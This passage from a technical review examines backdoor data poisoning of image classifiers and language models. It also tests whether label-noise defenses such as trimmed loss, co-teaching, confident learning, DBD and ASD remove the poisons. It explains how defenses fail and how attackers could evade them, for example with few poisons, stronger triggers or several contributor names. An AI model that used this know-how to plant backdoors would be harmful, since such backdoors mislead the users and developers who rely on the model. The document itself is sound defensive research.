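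The distribution of poisons across training batches also affects the attack's success. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied the number of poisoned texts in each batch used to train a language model. When batches held more of them, the model needed to see more poisons in total to reach the same attack success rate. The paper's hypothesis is that success depends mainly on the number of poisons but also on the number of successive updates that include them.

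Seddik and Seddik offer their theory as an explanation for the near-constant number of poisons in that paper's title, but it is at best a partial explanation. Under their feature-learning formula, if the clean data grows tenfold and the number of poisons stays the same, the trigger must still be about 1.8 times as strong.

### Augmentation

Augmentation changes the training images at random, for example by shifting or flipping them, so that the network trains on a slightly different version each time. *BackdoorBench* suggests that this is probably why the network learned BadNets slowly, since a small patch may not survive the changes.

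A common form of data augmentation adds a 4-pixel border around a CIFAR-10 image and cuts out a random window of the original size. A 3×3 trigger in the corner of the image stays whole in about 31% of the windows and disappears completely in about 40%. When it disappears, the example is an ordinary mislabelled image, and the network learns nothing about the trigger from it. A blended trigger covers the whole image, so most of it remains in any window.

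Li and colleagues trained on the poisoned data without augmentation because augmentation weakens backdoors, so their loss curves come from conditions that favour fast learning of the trigger. This may be why they found BadNets easy to learn and *BackdoorBench* did not. But the two studies also used different networks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

### Why the averages can mislead

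The toy model gives every image the same a, but some real images are much easier to classify than others. A clean image that the network gets wrong, with a = −1, has a loss of 1.31, the same as the mislabelled image in the first row of the table. An easy clean image with a = 4 has a loss of 0.02, lower than that of any poisoned image in the table.

Loss also varies among the poisons. If the trigger contributes b = 3, a poison made from an ambiguous picture with a = 0.5 has a loss of 0.08, while one made from an obvious truck with a = 4 has a loss of 1.31. The wrong label is harder to fit when the original picture is easier to recognize. Li and colleagues warn that their curves show averages. Some individual poisons can still have a high loss, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisons.

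The overlap grows as the network fits the clean data. Li and colleagues trained networks normally for 20 epochs with 10% BadNets poisons, then looked at the 1% of training examples with the lowest loss. Poisons made up only 26% of these examples on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, but 89% on a set of German traffic signs. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found a similar overlap with the blended attack on CIFAR-10. Most of the lowest-loss examples were poisons, but enough clean examples had similar losses that no fixed threshold could separate the two groups precisely. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, weak attacks make the two groups harder to separate because a network learns some clean examples about as easily as it learns the backdoor.

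The model also assumes that the network can fit a poison only through the trigger. A large network can instead memorise the individual image, as it does with random label errors. This lowers the training loss without increasing b. The trigger margin also depends on the rest of the data. Guo and colleagues found that cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, make the network learn the poisons more slowly because they train it to ignore the trigger.

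## Do small-loss selection and co-teaching keep the backdoor out?

Small-loss selection has stopped some simple attacks with a few hundred poisons, but it fails when there are many more poisons or when the network learns the trigger quickly. Co-teaching probably has the same weakness, although direct tests of it are hard to find. A filter can also remove most of the poisons and still leave enough to implant the backdoor.

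### Trimmed loss against a few hundred poisons

Shen and Sanghavi report the most favourable result. They tested trimmed loss on the four CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, each with 250 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They kept 98% of the data in each round, stopped training early in the first four rounds and trained fully in the fifth. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Original class → target class | Trigger | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, trimmed loss | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, trimmed loss |
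| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 2 | X | 97.5 | 0.1 | 90.32 | 90.31 |
| 9 → 4 | X | 96.3 | 0.6 | 89.83 | 90.02 |
| 6 → 0 | L | 98.1 | 1.3 | 89.83 | 89.84 |
| 2 → 8 | L | 97.9 | 1.2 | 90.23 | 89.70 |

A forget rate of 2% removes about 1,000 images, so at least 750 of them had correct labels. Losing them barely lowered clean accuracy.

Shen and Sanghavi say that the method performed poorly without early stopping, though they give no figures. By the end of ordinary training, the network has learned the trigger, so its losses no longer separate poisoned examples from clean ones. They also restarted the network from random parameters in every round, which prevents a backdoor learned in one round from carrying over into the next.

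The forget rate was also well matched to the attack, since it was four times the poisoning rate. With 2,500 poisoned samples, the same setting would have left at least 1,500 of them in the training set, even with a perfect ranking.

An independent comparison was less favourable. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) tested trimmed loss, two other existing defenses and their own new method against 24 attacks on CIFAR-10. The triggers ranged from a single pixel to a 3×3 checkerboard, and the attacker poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of one class (250, 500 or 1,000 images). A defense succeeded if the trigger changed the network's prediction from the correct class to the target class on fewer than 1% of test images.

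The best of the three existing defenses succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases, so trimmed loss succeeded in at most 5. But the 1% criterion is strict. Two of Shen and Sanghavi's own four results would fail it, even though an attack that works 1.3% of the time is of little use to most attackers. So the backdoor wasn't necessarily fully working in the other cases.

### Finding groups of examples that fit together

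Jin and colleagues think that trimmed loss does badly because it removes the same small number of examples in every round. Their own method also selects low-loss examples, but it keeps shrinking the selection:

1. Train the network on a random part of the current selection.
2. Compute the loss of every example in the dataset and select those with the lowest loss, averaging the losses over rounds to make them more stable.
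3. Repeat with a smaller selection each time, until it reaches a preset size.
4. Set this group aside and search the remaining data for the next one.

The aim is for each group to be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Jin and colleagues prove that this is possible if training on one kind of example doesn't help the network with the other. Under that condition, the group whose labels are easiest to predict after training on a random part of it contains only one kind of example. The practical algorithm only approximates the search for such a group, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

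In this approach, the defender trains a separate network on each group and tests it on all the others. If its predictions match more than half of a group's labels, that group gets a vote weighted by the size of the network's training group. A group counts as clean if it gets more than half of the total weight. The method doesn't need to assume that poisons have high or low loss.

Suppose the search splits 50,000 images into clean groups of 30,000 and 19,500 and a group of 500 triggered trucks labelled "deer". The networks trained on the clean groups classify the triggered images as trucks, so their predictions don't match the labels. The poisoned group gets only its own 500 votes, so the defender removes it. The method needs clean data to be in the majority.

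The method succeeded in 22 of the 24 cases, with a clean accuracy of about 91%, compared with 93% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. Larger triggers were harder to stop. When the trigger was an 8×8 image, such as a copyright sign, the method succeeded in 12 of 24 cases, and in only one of the eight cases where 20% of the class was poisoned.

### Self-paced learning, PRL(L) and bootstrapping

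A doctoral thesis whose author also developed PRL(L) tested that method, self-paced learning and bootstrapping under much heavier poisoning, at rates from 15% to 45%. Its version of self-paced learning kept a fixed share of each mini-batch, choosing the examples with the lowest loss.

The triggers were a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard in the corner and a random noise image blended in at α = 0.1. A ResNet-32 trained for 100 epochs, and the results are averages over the last ten epochs of three runs. The defender had no clean validation set for choosing when to stop training.

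The attack had several target classes, and the thesis reports how often the network assigned triggered images to their true class. The attack success rate can't exceed 100% minus this figure. If the network is as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones, the trigger has no visible effect. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, then on triggered ones.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Ordinary training | Bootstrapping | Self-paced learning | PRL(L) |
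| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 15% | 85.4 / 2.1 | 85.2 / 2.1 | 77.4 / 34.6 | 82.1 / 81.7 |
| Patch | 25% | 85.2 / 2.1 | 85.3 / 2.0 | 69.5 / 10.9 | 78.6 / 45.9 |
| Patch | 35% | 84.7 / 2.0 | 84.9 / 2.0 | 60.2 / 11.7 | 73.6 / 31.3 |
| Blended | 15% | 85.3 / 2.3 | 85.5 / 2.2 | 76.3 / 11.6 | 77.5 / 6.4 |
| Blended | 25% | 85.1 / 2.0 | 85.0 / 2.1 | 67.9 / 11.6 | 71.5 / 6.8 |
| Blended | 35% | 84.7 / 2.0 | 84.7 / 1.9 | 60.5 / 12.7 | 66.2 / 9.4 |

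Bootstrapping did nothing to stop either trigger. PRL(L) stopped the patch at a poisoning rate of 15% but failed almost completely against the blended trigger at the same rate. At 25%, it averaged 45.9% against the patch, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Its success at 15% did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where it correctly classified only 15.2% of images with the patch.

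Self-paced learning failed in all six settings and lost a lot of clean accuracy. A filter has these effects when it discards clean examples and keeps poisons. If a filter with a forget rate of 25% kept every poison at a poisoning rate of 25%, poisons would make up a third of the remaining data. If both rates were 45%, poisons would make up 82%.

On MNIST, self-paced learning failed abruptly as the poisoning rate rose. With the blended trigger, it classified 97.4% of triggered images correctly at a poisoning rate of 15% but only 6.4% at 25%, and its clean accuracy fell from 97.3% to 77.8%. Feedback could explain this, because each poisoned image that the filter keeps helps the network learn the trigger, which lowers the loss on the other poisoned images and makes the filter more likely to keep them too.

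These poisoning rates are far higher than most attackers need, and results with several target classes are hard to compare with those for the single-target attacks above. The results show that the filters can fail badly, but not where failure begins at the lower rates an attacker would be more likely to use.

### Adding worst-case perturbations

Poisons would behave more like ordinary label noise if small changes to an image couldn't change the network's answer so much. The thesis tries to bring this about with a minimax wrapper, a training procedure that can be put around any label-noise method. "Minimax" means that the network minimises its loss under the perturbation that would maximise it:

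min over f, max over ‖c‖ ≤ τ, of the average loss of f(x + c) on label y.

Here c is a perturbation added to the images and τ is its maximum size, which should be at least the size of the trigger. With a filter such as PRL(L), each training step works as follows:

1. Apply the filter to a mini-batch to select the examples it trusts.
2. For each pixel, work out whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss on each trusted example. Average these directions and multiply by τ to get the perturbation c.
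3. Add c to the images in the mini-batch, keeping the pixel values within their valid range.
4. Apply the same filter to the perturbed images and update the network on the examples it selects.

For example, with 128 images and a forget rate of 25%, the filter keeps 96. Suppose brightening one pixel would raise the loss on 72 of them and lower it on 24. The average direction is (72 − 24)/96 = 0.5. With τ = 0.05, the value used in the thesis, the procedure brightens that pixel by 0.025.

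Step 1 matters because an untrusted label can point the perturbation in the wrong direction. Perturbing a triggered truck labelled "deer" to raise its loss makes the network less likely to classify it as a deer, which doesn't train the network to resist the trigger. Step 1 is also the wrapper's weak point, because the filter may accept poisoned examples as clean if the network has already learned the trigger.

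### What the bound guarantees

The thesis supports the wrapper with a bound that holds with high probability:

R_t ≤ R_c + L(2τ + ετ) + Γ.

- R_t is the expected loss on new triggered images, judged by their true labels.
- R_c is the average loss on the training images after adding c, also judged by their true labels.
- L limits how much the loss can change for a given change in the input.
- ε is the poisoning rate.
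- Γ allows for the difference between training data and new data. It shrinks with more training examples and grows with the number of parameters.

The network does well on triggered images if it does well on perturbed training images and its loss changes slowly with the input. The trigger and c each have size at most τ, so they differ by at most 2τ. A fraction ε of the training images already contains the trigger, which moves the average image by at most ετ.

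With τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the bracket equals 0.1125. This adds about 0.11 to the bound if L is 1, and 2.25 if L is 20, which is about the loss of a random guess among ten classes. When a backdoor succeeds, a small trigger changes the loss a great deal, so L is large. Training on perturbed images should reduce L, but the defender can't easily check that it is small everywhere. For large networks, Γ alone may be too big for the guarantee to be useful.

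The bound also depends on three assumptions, and the experiments don't fully meet them.

The theorem requires the trigger to be small and fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a black-and-white patch can change a pixel by as much as 1, which is 20 times the limit of 0.05. The blended trigger can also exceed the limit, and the change it makes, α(k − x), differs from image to image. The bound doesn't strictly cover either trigger, so the results below are evidence about the procedure but don't test the theorem.

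Less than half of each class may be corrupted. An attack with many target classes can spread the wrong labels across them, but a single-target attack on CIFAR-10 at 15%, the lowest poisoning rate in the thesis, would make 60% of the labels in the target class wrong.

Finally, the wrapper relies on the label-noise method to keep the loss R_c low, even though nobody knows the true labels needed to compute it. The thesis gives a guarantee for PRL(L), but the guarantee requires a condition on the loss that deep networks may not satisfy.

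### Results with the wrapper

The next table lists the same attacks in the same order, with clean accuracy first. "Perturbation only" means training on perturbed images without any label-noise method.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Perturbation only | Wrapped bootstrapping | Wrapped self-paced learning | Wrapped PRL(L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 15% | 66.8 / 66.6 | 82.6 / 3.1 | 77.7 / 77.6 | 80.3 / 80.2 |
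| Patch | 25% | 64.0 / 64.0 | 81.9 / 2.8 | 68.5 / 22.2 | 78.2 / 78.1 |
| Patch | 35% | 60.3 / 60.2 | 81.8 / 2.7 | 58.9 / 15.4 | 75.1 / 75.0 |
| Blended | 15% | 66.1 / 65.2 | 81.4 / 25.0 | 75.7 / 74.8 | 80.1 / 79.7 |
| Blended | 25% | 58.9 / 57.0 | 80.9 / 33.3 | 65.1 / 52.4 | 77.8 / 77.0 |
| Blended | 35% | 50.1 / 47.8 | 80.6 / 13.1 | 60.2 / 50.8 | 74.3 / 73.2 |

Wrapped PRL(L) was almost as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones in all six settings. Its clean accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than with ordinary training. It was less reliable at a poisoning rate of 45%, where it correctly classified 58.9% of images with the patch and 49.9% of those with the blended trigger. Perturbation alone also removed most of the trigger's effect, but it lowered clean accuracy much more.

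The label-noise method made a large difference. Wrapped self-paced learning failed against the patch at 25%. Wrapped bootstrapping failed against the patch at every rate on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 at 15% it raised accuracy on images with the patch from 5.2% to 44.7%. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have trouble predicting which combination will work.

Wrapped PRL(L) also wasn't always clearly better than defenses that don't treat poisons as label noise. Against the blended trigger at 25%, spectral signatures, which removes examples with unusual internal representations, reached 81.2% on clean images and 75.4% on triggered ones. It did 3.4 points better than wrapped PRL(L) on clean images and 1.6 points worse on triggered ones.

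Another experiment set the forget rate at 50%, as a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate might do. When the true rate was 15%, wrapped PRL(L) still stopped both triggers, but its clean accuracy fell from about 80% to 68%. When the true rate was 45%, it correctly classified only 27.0% of images with the patch.

The thesis also tests the label-noise method in just one part of the wrapper at a time. With the patch at a 15% poisoning rate, PRL(L) gave 80.8% accuracy on triggered images when used only to help choose the perturbation, and 2.8% when used only to select training examples. The thesis concludes that choosing the perturbation matters more, but the clean accuracies make this hard to accept without further evidence. Clean accuracy stays near 83% at every poisoning rate in the version that filters the training examples, and falls from 80.9% to 70.0% in the version that doesn't.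 Elsewhere in the thesis, filtering lowers clean accuracy as the poisoning rate rises, so the labels of the two versions may have been swapped.

A variant replaces the perturbations with features that the network learns from unlabelled images. The defender then trains only the final layer on the given labels, using PRL(L) and a limit on how strongly that layer can react to a change in the features. One test used labels for only a fifth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, plus extra images from CIFAR-100. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the variant correctly classified 80.8% of images with the patch, compared with 60.9% for wrapped PRL(L). Without the limit on the final layer, the variant's accuracy on these images was 26.9%, so the label-free features weren't enough by themselves.

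### What to expect from co-teaching

*Co-teaching* tests the method against label noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not against backdoors. A brief search found no later tests of co-teaching against backdoors, though some may exist. The closest evidence comes from the thesis's version of self-paced learning, which also selects low-loss examples within each mini-batch but uses a single network.

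Exchanging selections can't correct a mistake that both networks make, and a backdoor is probably such a mistake. Both networks train on hundreds of examples containing the trigger and can learn the same rule from them, so both will tend to select the poisoned examples.

Co-teaching's schedule also discards too few examples early in training. With a final forget rate of 20% reached over ten epochs, it discards 2% of each mini-batch in the first epoch and 4% in the second. If 10% of the dataset is poisoned, most poisons stay in training during both epochs, even if the networks give every poison a higher loss than any clean example. In six of the nine attacks that Li and colleagues ran at a 10% poisoning rate, the network had almost completely fitted the poisons by the end of the second epoch. By the time co-teaching discards 20%, the poisons could be among the examples it is most likely to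 keep.

With fewer poisons or a weaker trigger, the network may take longer to learn the backdoor. Co-teaching could then discard the poisons, as trimmed loss did with 250 poisons. It could also do better than a single network if some poisons get through the filter by chance. These are inferences from how the method works, and a direct test could prove them wrong.

### Why removing most of the poisons may not be enough

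Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and the defender uses a forget rate of 5%, so the filter discards 2,500 images. If it catches 90% of the poisons, it removes 450 poisons and 2,050 clean images, and 50 poisons remain. The table shows how these counts change with the share of poisons caught.

| Share of poisons caught | Poisons removed | Good images removed | Poisons left | Poisoning rate afterwards |
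| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.05% |
| 5%, as with random removal | 25 | 2,475 | 475 | 1.00% |
| 50% | 250 | 2,250 | 250 | 0.53% |
| 90% | 450 | 2,050 | 50 | 0.11% |
| 98% | 490 | 2,010 | 10 | 0.02% |

Losing about 4% of the good images is usually tolerable. The 50 remaining poisons are the greater concern, because Li and colleagues report that two of their attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, can succeed with 50 or 100 poisons. A filter that catches 90% of the poisons, which is accurate by most standards, could therefore still fail to stop such an attack.

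However, the remaining poisons are the ones with the lowest loss, often because the original picture was ambiguous. In the linear model from the previous section, an example that the network already fits well adds little to the trigger's weight. Fifty remaining poisons may therefore be less effective at implanting the backdoor than 50 chosen at random. But much of this difference could disappear after the defender restarts training, because the new network hasn't learned the trigger yet.

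Repeating the filter can help if the first round removes enough poisons. The next network then learns the trigger more slowly, so the remaining poisons are more likely to have a high loss. If the first round mostly removes good images, repeating the filter makes things worse by raising the poisoning rate.

### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

A few hundred poisons can backdoor a language model even when its training set is large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a denial-of-service attack, in which the trigger makes the model's output useless, though an attempt with 100 failed.

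Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of about 22 with no loss of attack success. These documents don't have class labels, so the result doesn't carry over directly to dirty-label attacks on image classifiers, but it agrees with the face recognition attack by Chen and colleagues, which needed only 115 images.

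If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisons rather than their share of the dataset, filtering gets harder as datasets grow. In a dataset of ten million examples with 250 poisons, a filter that catches 99% of the poisons but also removes 1% of the good examples would discard about 100,000 good examples to remove 247 or 248 poisons. A defender who wanted to lose fewer good examples would have to accept a greater risk of missing poisons.

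*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poison can implant a backdoor in linear models and in networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Many earlier guarantees for attackers were useful only when poisons were numerous or made up a large share of the data. The proof applies to a carefully designed poison, so it doesn't mean that one ordinary image with a sticker would be enough.

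The poisoning rate still matters in some settings. In several of the experiments described earlier, image classifiers learned the trigger more slowly at lower rates. Trigger strength matters too. *RPP* (2026) reports success rates above 95% with 0.3% of the data poisoned when some classes were much larger than others, but also limiting the trigger's size made all the tested attacks much less effective.

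The share of poisoned data also affects how well a defense separates poisons from clean data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that its defense had lower clean accuracy against BadNets and the blended attack when only 1% of the data was poisoned, and attributes this to the weakness of these attacks at that rate. A low share may help small-loss selection because the network learns the poisons more slowly, but the filter then has to find nearly all of them.

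## Can confident learning and relabelling find the poisoned labels?

Confident learning and relabelling both compare an example's label with a model's prediction, so they can find a poisoned label only if the model predicts a different label. A model trained on the poisoned labels has often learned the trigger, so it predicts the attacker's label too. If the model was instead trained without those labels, it should still classify a dog image containing the trigger as a dog, which exposes the wrong label.

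### Cross-validation does not hide the trigger

Confident learning trains its models by cross-validation on the mislabelled dataset itself, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes. The models can therefore learn a mistake that repeats throughout the data, such as the "letter" label on memos in RVL-CDIP or the pairing of a trigger with a target class in a backdoor attack.

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 CIFAR-10 images and labels them all "cat". The defender splits the 50,000 images at random into five folds and trains five models, each on four of the folds. About 100 poisons land in each fold, so the model that classifies a held-out poison has trained on about 400 others with the same trigger and label. Changing the number of folds barely helps. With ten folds each model trains on about 450 poisons, and with two it trains on about 250, but they always make up about 1% of its training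 data because a random split doesn't change the poisoning rate.

Now take one of the poisons, a triggered dog labelled "cat". Suppose that genuine cats have a mean held-out cat probability of 0.80 and that the poisons, thanks to the trigger, have a mean of 0.97. The cat threshold is the average over all 5,500 images with that label:

(5,000 × 0.80 + 500 × 0.97) / 5,500 ≈ 0.815.

Let the dog threshold be 0.78. The table compares a model that has learned the trigger with one that hasn't. The model that hasn't learned it gives the poisons an average cat probability of only 0.05, which lowers the cat threshold to about 0.73.

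| Model | Cat probability | Dog probability | Threshold passed | How confident learning counts the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has learned the trigger | 0.97 | 0.02 | cat | labelled cat, probably cat |
| Has not learned the trigger | 0.08 | 0.85 | dog | labelled cat, probably dog |

In the first row, the method counts the poison as a correctly labelled cat. The other removal rules also miss it, and they rank the average genuine cat as more suspicious. One removes the images with the lowest cat probability, and this image has one of the highest. Another removes the images whose dog probability exceeds their cat probability by the most, and here the difference is −0.95.

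Confident learning should still work against a trigger that is too weak or too rare for the fold models to learn. A defender who knows who supplied each example could also put all of one contributor's data in the same fold. If a single contributor supplied all the poisons, the model that scores them would not have been trained on any examples with the trigger. An attacker could get around this by contributing under several names.

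### Direct tests on backdoored data

Few studies seem to have tested confident learning on backdoored data. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, after poisoning 9% of the images and giving ordinary wrong labels to another 10%. Across six attacks, confident learning found between 33.1% and 49.7% of the bad examples, averaging 36.3%. It wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the good ones.

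Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of the examples that confident learning found were poisons. Ordinary errors made up about 53% (10/19) of the bad examples, so the method could have achieved all of these scores without finding any poisons. The result is consistent with the cross-validation argument but doesn't prove it.

SimiFeat, another label-noise method, checks each label against the labels of similar images. One version found 75.1% of the bad examples on average. Even if it found every ordinary error, it must also have found almost half of the poisons. Label-noise methods can therefore sometimes find poisons, depending on how they measure similarity between images.

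### The same check on different features

Dey and Islam isolated this factor by running the same label check on several sets of features. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before its final layer. For each image, the check finds the 20 images with the most similar feature vectors and calculates the share with a different label, and a high share suggests that the image's label is wrong.

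They applied it to FLIP, an attack that changes only the labels, in this case 1,500 of them in CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC for the version of the attack that makes the network classify dog images containing the trigger as cats.

| Source of the features | Labels the feature network trained on | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network under attack | Poisoned | 0.546 |
| The same type of network | Correct | 0.995 |
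| DINOv2, a public image model | None | 0.967 |

With features from the poisoned network, the check was hardly better than chance. To fit the wrong labels, that network had to move the mislabelled images closer to the class the attacker chose. The second row shows that features from a labelled training run expose wrong labels very well when the training labels are correct, but a defender with correct labels wouldn't need the check.

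The poisoned network's loss identified the poisons better than its features did, but still poorly, with an AUC of 0.757. A loss filter that caught 90% of the poisons would also have deleted 29,393 correctly labelled images. Catching the same share by comparing each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class would have deleted 2,082.

Label-free features don't suit every defense. Activation clustering looks for two separate groups of images within each class, regardless of whether their labels are plausible. Inside the cat class, it had an AUC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. It relies on structure that the poisoned network creates, which DINOv2 wouldn't be expected to create because it was trained without labels.

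### Confident learning on label-free features

Confident learning was not a good defense, even with good features. Dey and Islam ran cleanlab on the DINOv2 features, deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the network. For comparison, they deleted the same number of images using the class averages. They computed these averages from the given labels, after dropping the 20% of each class furthest from a first estimate.

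| Attack | Images deleted | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, cleanlab | Attack success, class averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck → deer | 2,981 | 99.7% | 51.3% | 0.2% |
| Dog → cat | 2,728 | 94.7% | 67.3% | 25.7% |

For dog → cat, the class averages were the better defense, even though cleanlab had the higher AUC (0.959 against 0.951). AUC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, most of which no defender would consider deleting, whereas the retrained network depends only on which images are in the first few thousand. The area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.727 for the class averages and 0.353 for cleanlab.

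No FLIP training image contains the trigger, so the trigger can't explain cleanlab's failure here. The results are therefore weak evidence of how cleanlab would perform on the same features against BadNets or the blended attack, where the poisons aren't chosen to be persuasive label errors.

Even the better check left about a quarter of each of the dog → cat, cat → dog and car → truck attacks in place. Some dogs also resemble cats in the DINOv2 features. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs that would match at least half of their neighbours if relabelled "cat", but no trucks that would do so if relabelled "deer". They trained networks for only one pair with a count of zero, so resemblance between classes is a plausible explanation for what the check missed, but not an established rule.

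### Why a high loss points to wrong labels again

*Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami et al., 2022) uses a linear classifier to show how wrong labels give the trigger its influence. The argument resembles the earlier toy model, in which an image's content adds a margin a for its true class and the trigger adds a margin b for the target class. If the classifier assigns both the original image and its poisoned copy their given labels with a margin of at least m, then a ≥ m and b − a ≥ m, so b ≥ 2m. Only the wrong label forces the classifier to give the trigger this much weight. Features learned without labels should change only slightly when the image changes slightly.

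Self-supervised learning produces such features by training the network on a task that needs no labels. SimCLR, the method that Wang and colleagues use, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, using changes such as cropping and colour distortion. It trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to give copies of different images different ones. The alterations leave mostly the subject of the picture intact, so a dog image with a trigger gets features similar to those of other dog images. The alterations also damage many triggers.

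Suppose the defender freezes these features and trains only a final layer on the poisoned labels. If the features don't encode the trigger, the final layer can't distinguish a triggered dog from an ordinary one. With 500 poisons drawn evenly from nine classes, about 56 of the 5,000 dogs (1.1%) are labelled "cat". The best final layer therefore predicts "cat" with probability 0.011 for a typical dog. Its loss is then about 4.5 on the poisons and 0.01 on the correctly labelled dogs, so small-loss selection removes the poisons as it would ordinary label noise.

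The gap in loss between poisoned and correctly labelled images narrows if the attacker takes all the poisons from one class. With 500 poisoned dogs, 10% of the dogs are labelled "cat", and the loss is 2.3 for the poisoned dogs and 0.11 for the rest. With 2,500, half of the dogs are labelled "cat", and both losses are 0.69. The loss then gives no information about which dogs have the right label, even though the features don't depend on the trigger at all.

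### Nearest neighbours in label-free features

Wang and colleagues clean the dataset once, before training the classifier:

1. Train a network with SimCLR on all the images, without their labels.
2. Predict a class for each image from the labels of its neighbours in the SimCLR features.
3. Reject the image if the prediction differs from its label.
4. If the prediction is confident enough, put the rejected image back with the predicted label. Otherwise delete it.

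They tried two ways to predict an image's label. The first takes the most common label among the image's k nearest neighbours, where k is half the size of a class, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10. With so many neighbours, a few hundred poisons have little effect on the vote. The second gives each class an "energy" score and picks the class with the highest. The score is based on the image's average similarity to the images with that label, with close matches counting much more than distant ones.

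The defender sets the confidence threshold for relabelling using the images that passed the check. A rejected image returns only if its prediction is more confident than 80% of the predictions for those images, so the defender doesn't need to know how many images are poisoned.

When CIFAR-10 contained 1,000 BadNets poisons, the neighbour vote rejected 96.8% of them and 11% of the clean images. After relabelling and retraining, the attack success rate was 4.2%, compared with 98.4% without the defense, and clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.4%. Against four triggers, including the blended attack, the two versions of the method left attack success rates between 1.3% and 4.9%.

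The check works only if the features group images by subject. Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, a network that also trains without labels and learns to compress and reconstruct images. The check then rejected 78% of the clean images, and clean accuracy fell to 51%.

### DBD: freeze the features, then filter by loss

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* introduced a defense, DBD, that uses the loss on label-free features instead of a neighbour vote. It has three stages:

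1. Train the main part of the network with SimCLR, without labels.
2. Freeze that part and train the final layers on all the labelled data, poisons included. Treat the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as trustworthy.
3. Remove the labels from the other half but keep the images, and train the whole network on both halves.

The second stage uses symmetric cross-entropy as its label-noise loss. This adds a term proportional to 1 − p to the usual cross-entropy, where p is the probability the model gives the example's assigned label. In a test with 20% BadNets poisons, symmetric cross-entropy separated the poisons from the clean examples more clearly than ordinary cross-entropy did.

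The third stage uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. For each unlabelled image, the network estimates a label from its predictions on altered copies and then trains on that label. The network can therefore still learn from the half of the dataset whose labels DBD discards. In CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, that half includes at least 22,500 images whose original labels were correct.

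The paper also tested versions of DBD with parts removed at that poisoning rate. WaNet, the third attack in the table, warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. All figures are percentages.

| Version | BadNets, attack success | Blended, attack success | WaNet, attack success | Clean accuracy with BadNets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 100 | 98.25 | 98.64 | 94.92 |
| DBD with features learned from the poisoned labels | 100 | 99.93 | 98.40 | 93.66 |
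| Stages 1 and 2 only, ordinary cross-entropy | 5.20 | 12.19 | 9.48 | 82.25 |
| Stages 1 and 2 only, symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12 | 6.24 | 7.08 | 82.34 |
| Full DBD | 0.96 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 92.41 |

The second row is the most informative because the only difference is whether the features were learned from the poisoned labels. The loss filter, the label-noise loss and the semi-supervised training are the same. With that change, the defense had no effect on any of the three attacks.

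Freezing features learned without labels removed most of the backdoor even without a filter, but lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points. Some of the remaining attack success is probably ordinary error, because the target class was "cat", which classifiers often confuse with "dog". The third stage recovered most of the lost accuracy and further reduced the attack success rate.

DBD loses some of its protection in the third stage, when the features start to change again. It also selects a new trusted half of the data after every epoch, so a few poisons that get in can start the same feedback as in self-paced learning. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened in their tests, where the attack success rate against DBD rose to nearly 100% as they increased the number of poisons with one faint trigger spread over the whole image. The DBD paper reports that the defense works at poisoning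 rates up to 20%, but its tests did not include that trigger. Wang and colleagues filter only once, and their method still worked with 10% of the data poisoned.

### ASD: start from a few clean images

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, criticise DBD for its expensive first stage and for training the final layers on every poisoned label. Their alternative, ASD, starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. It trains the network on those labels and treats the rest of the dataset as unlabelled. The trusted set then grows in three phases:

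1. For 60 epochs, ASD keeps adding the images with the lowest loss within each class, ten more per class every five epochs.
2. For the next 30 epochs, it trusts the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, it also looks for correctly labelled images that the network finds difficult.

Poisons have a high loss in the first two phases because the network has trained on few labels that link the trigger to the target class. The second phase also helps by switching from selecting the same number of images per class to ranking images across all classes, which can take fewer from the target class. That class has the most wrong labels, so selecting equal numbers would eventually mean accepting poisons from it.

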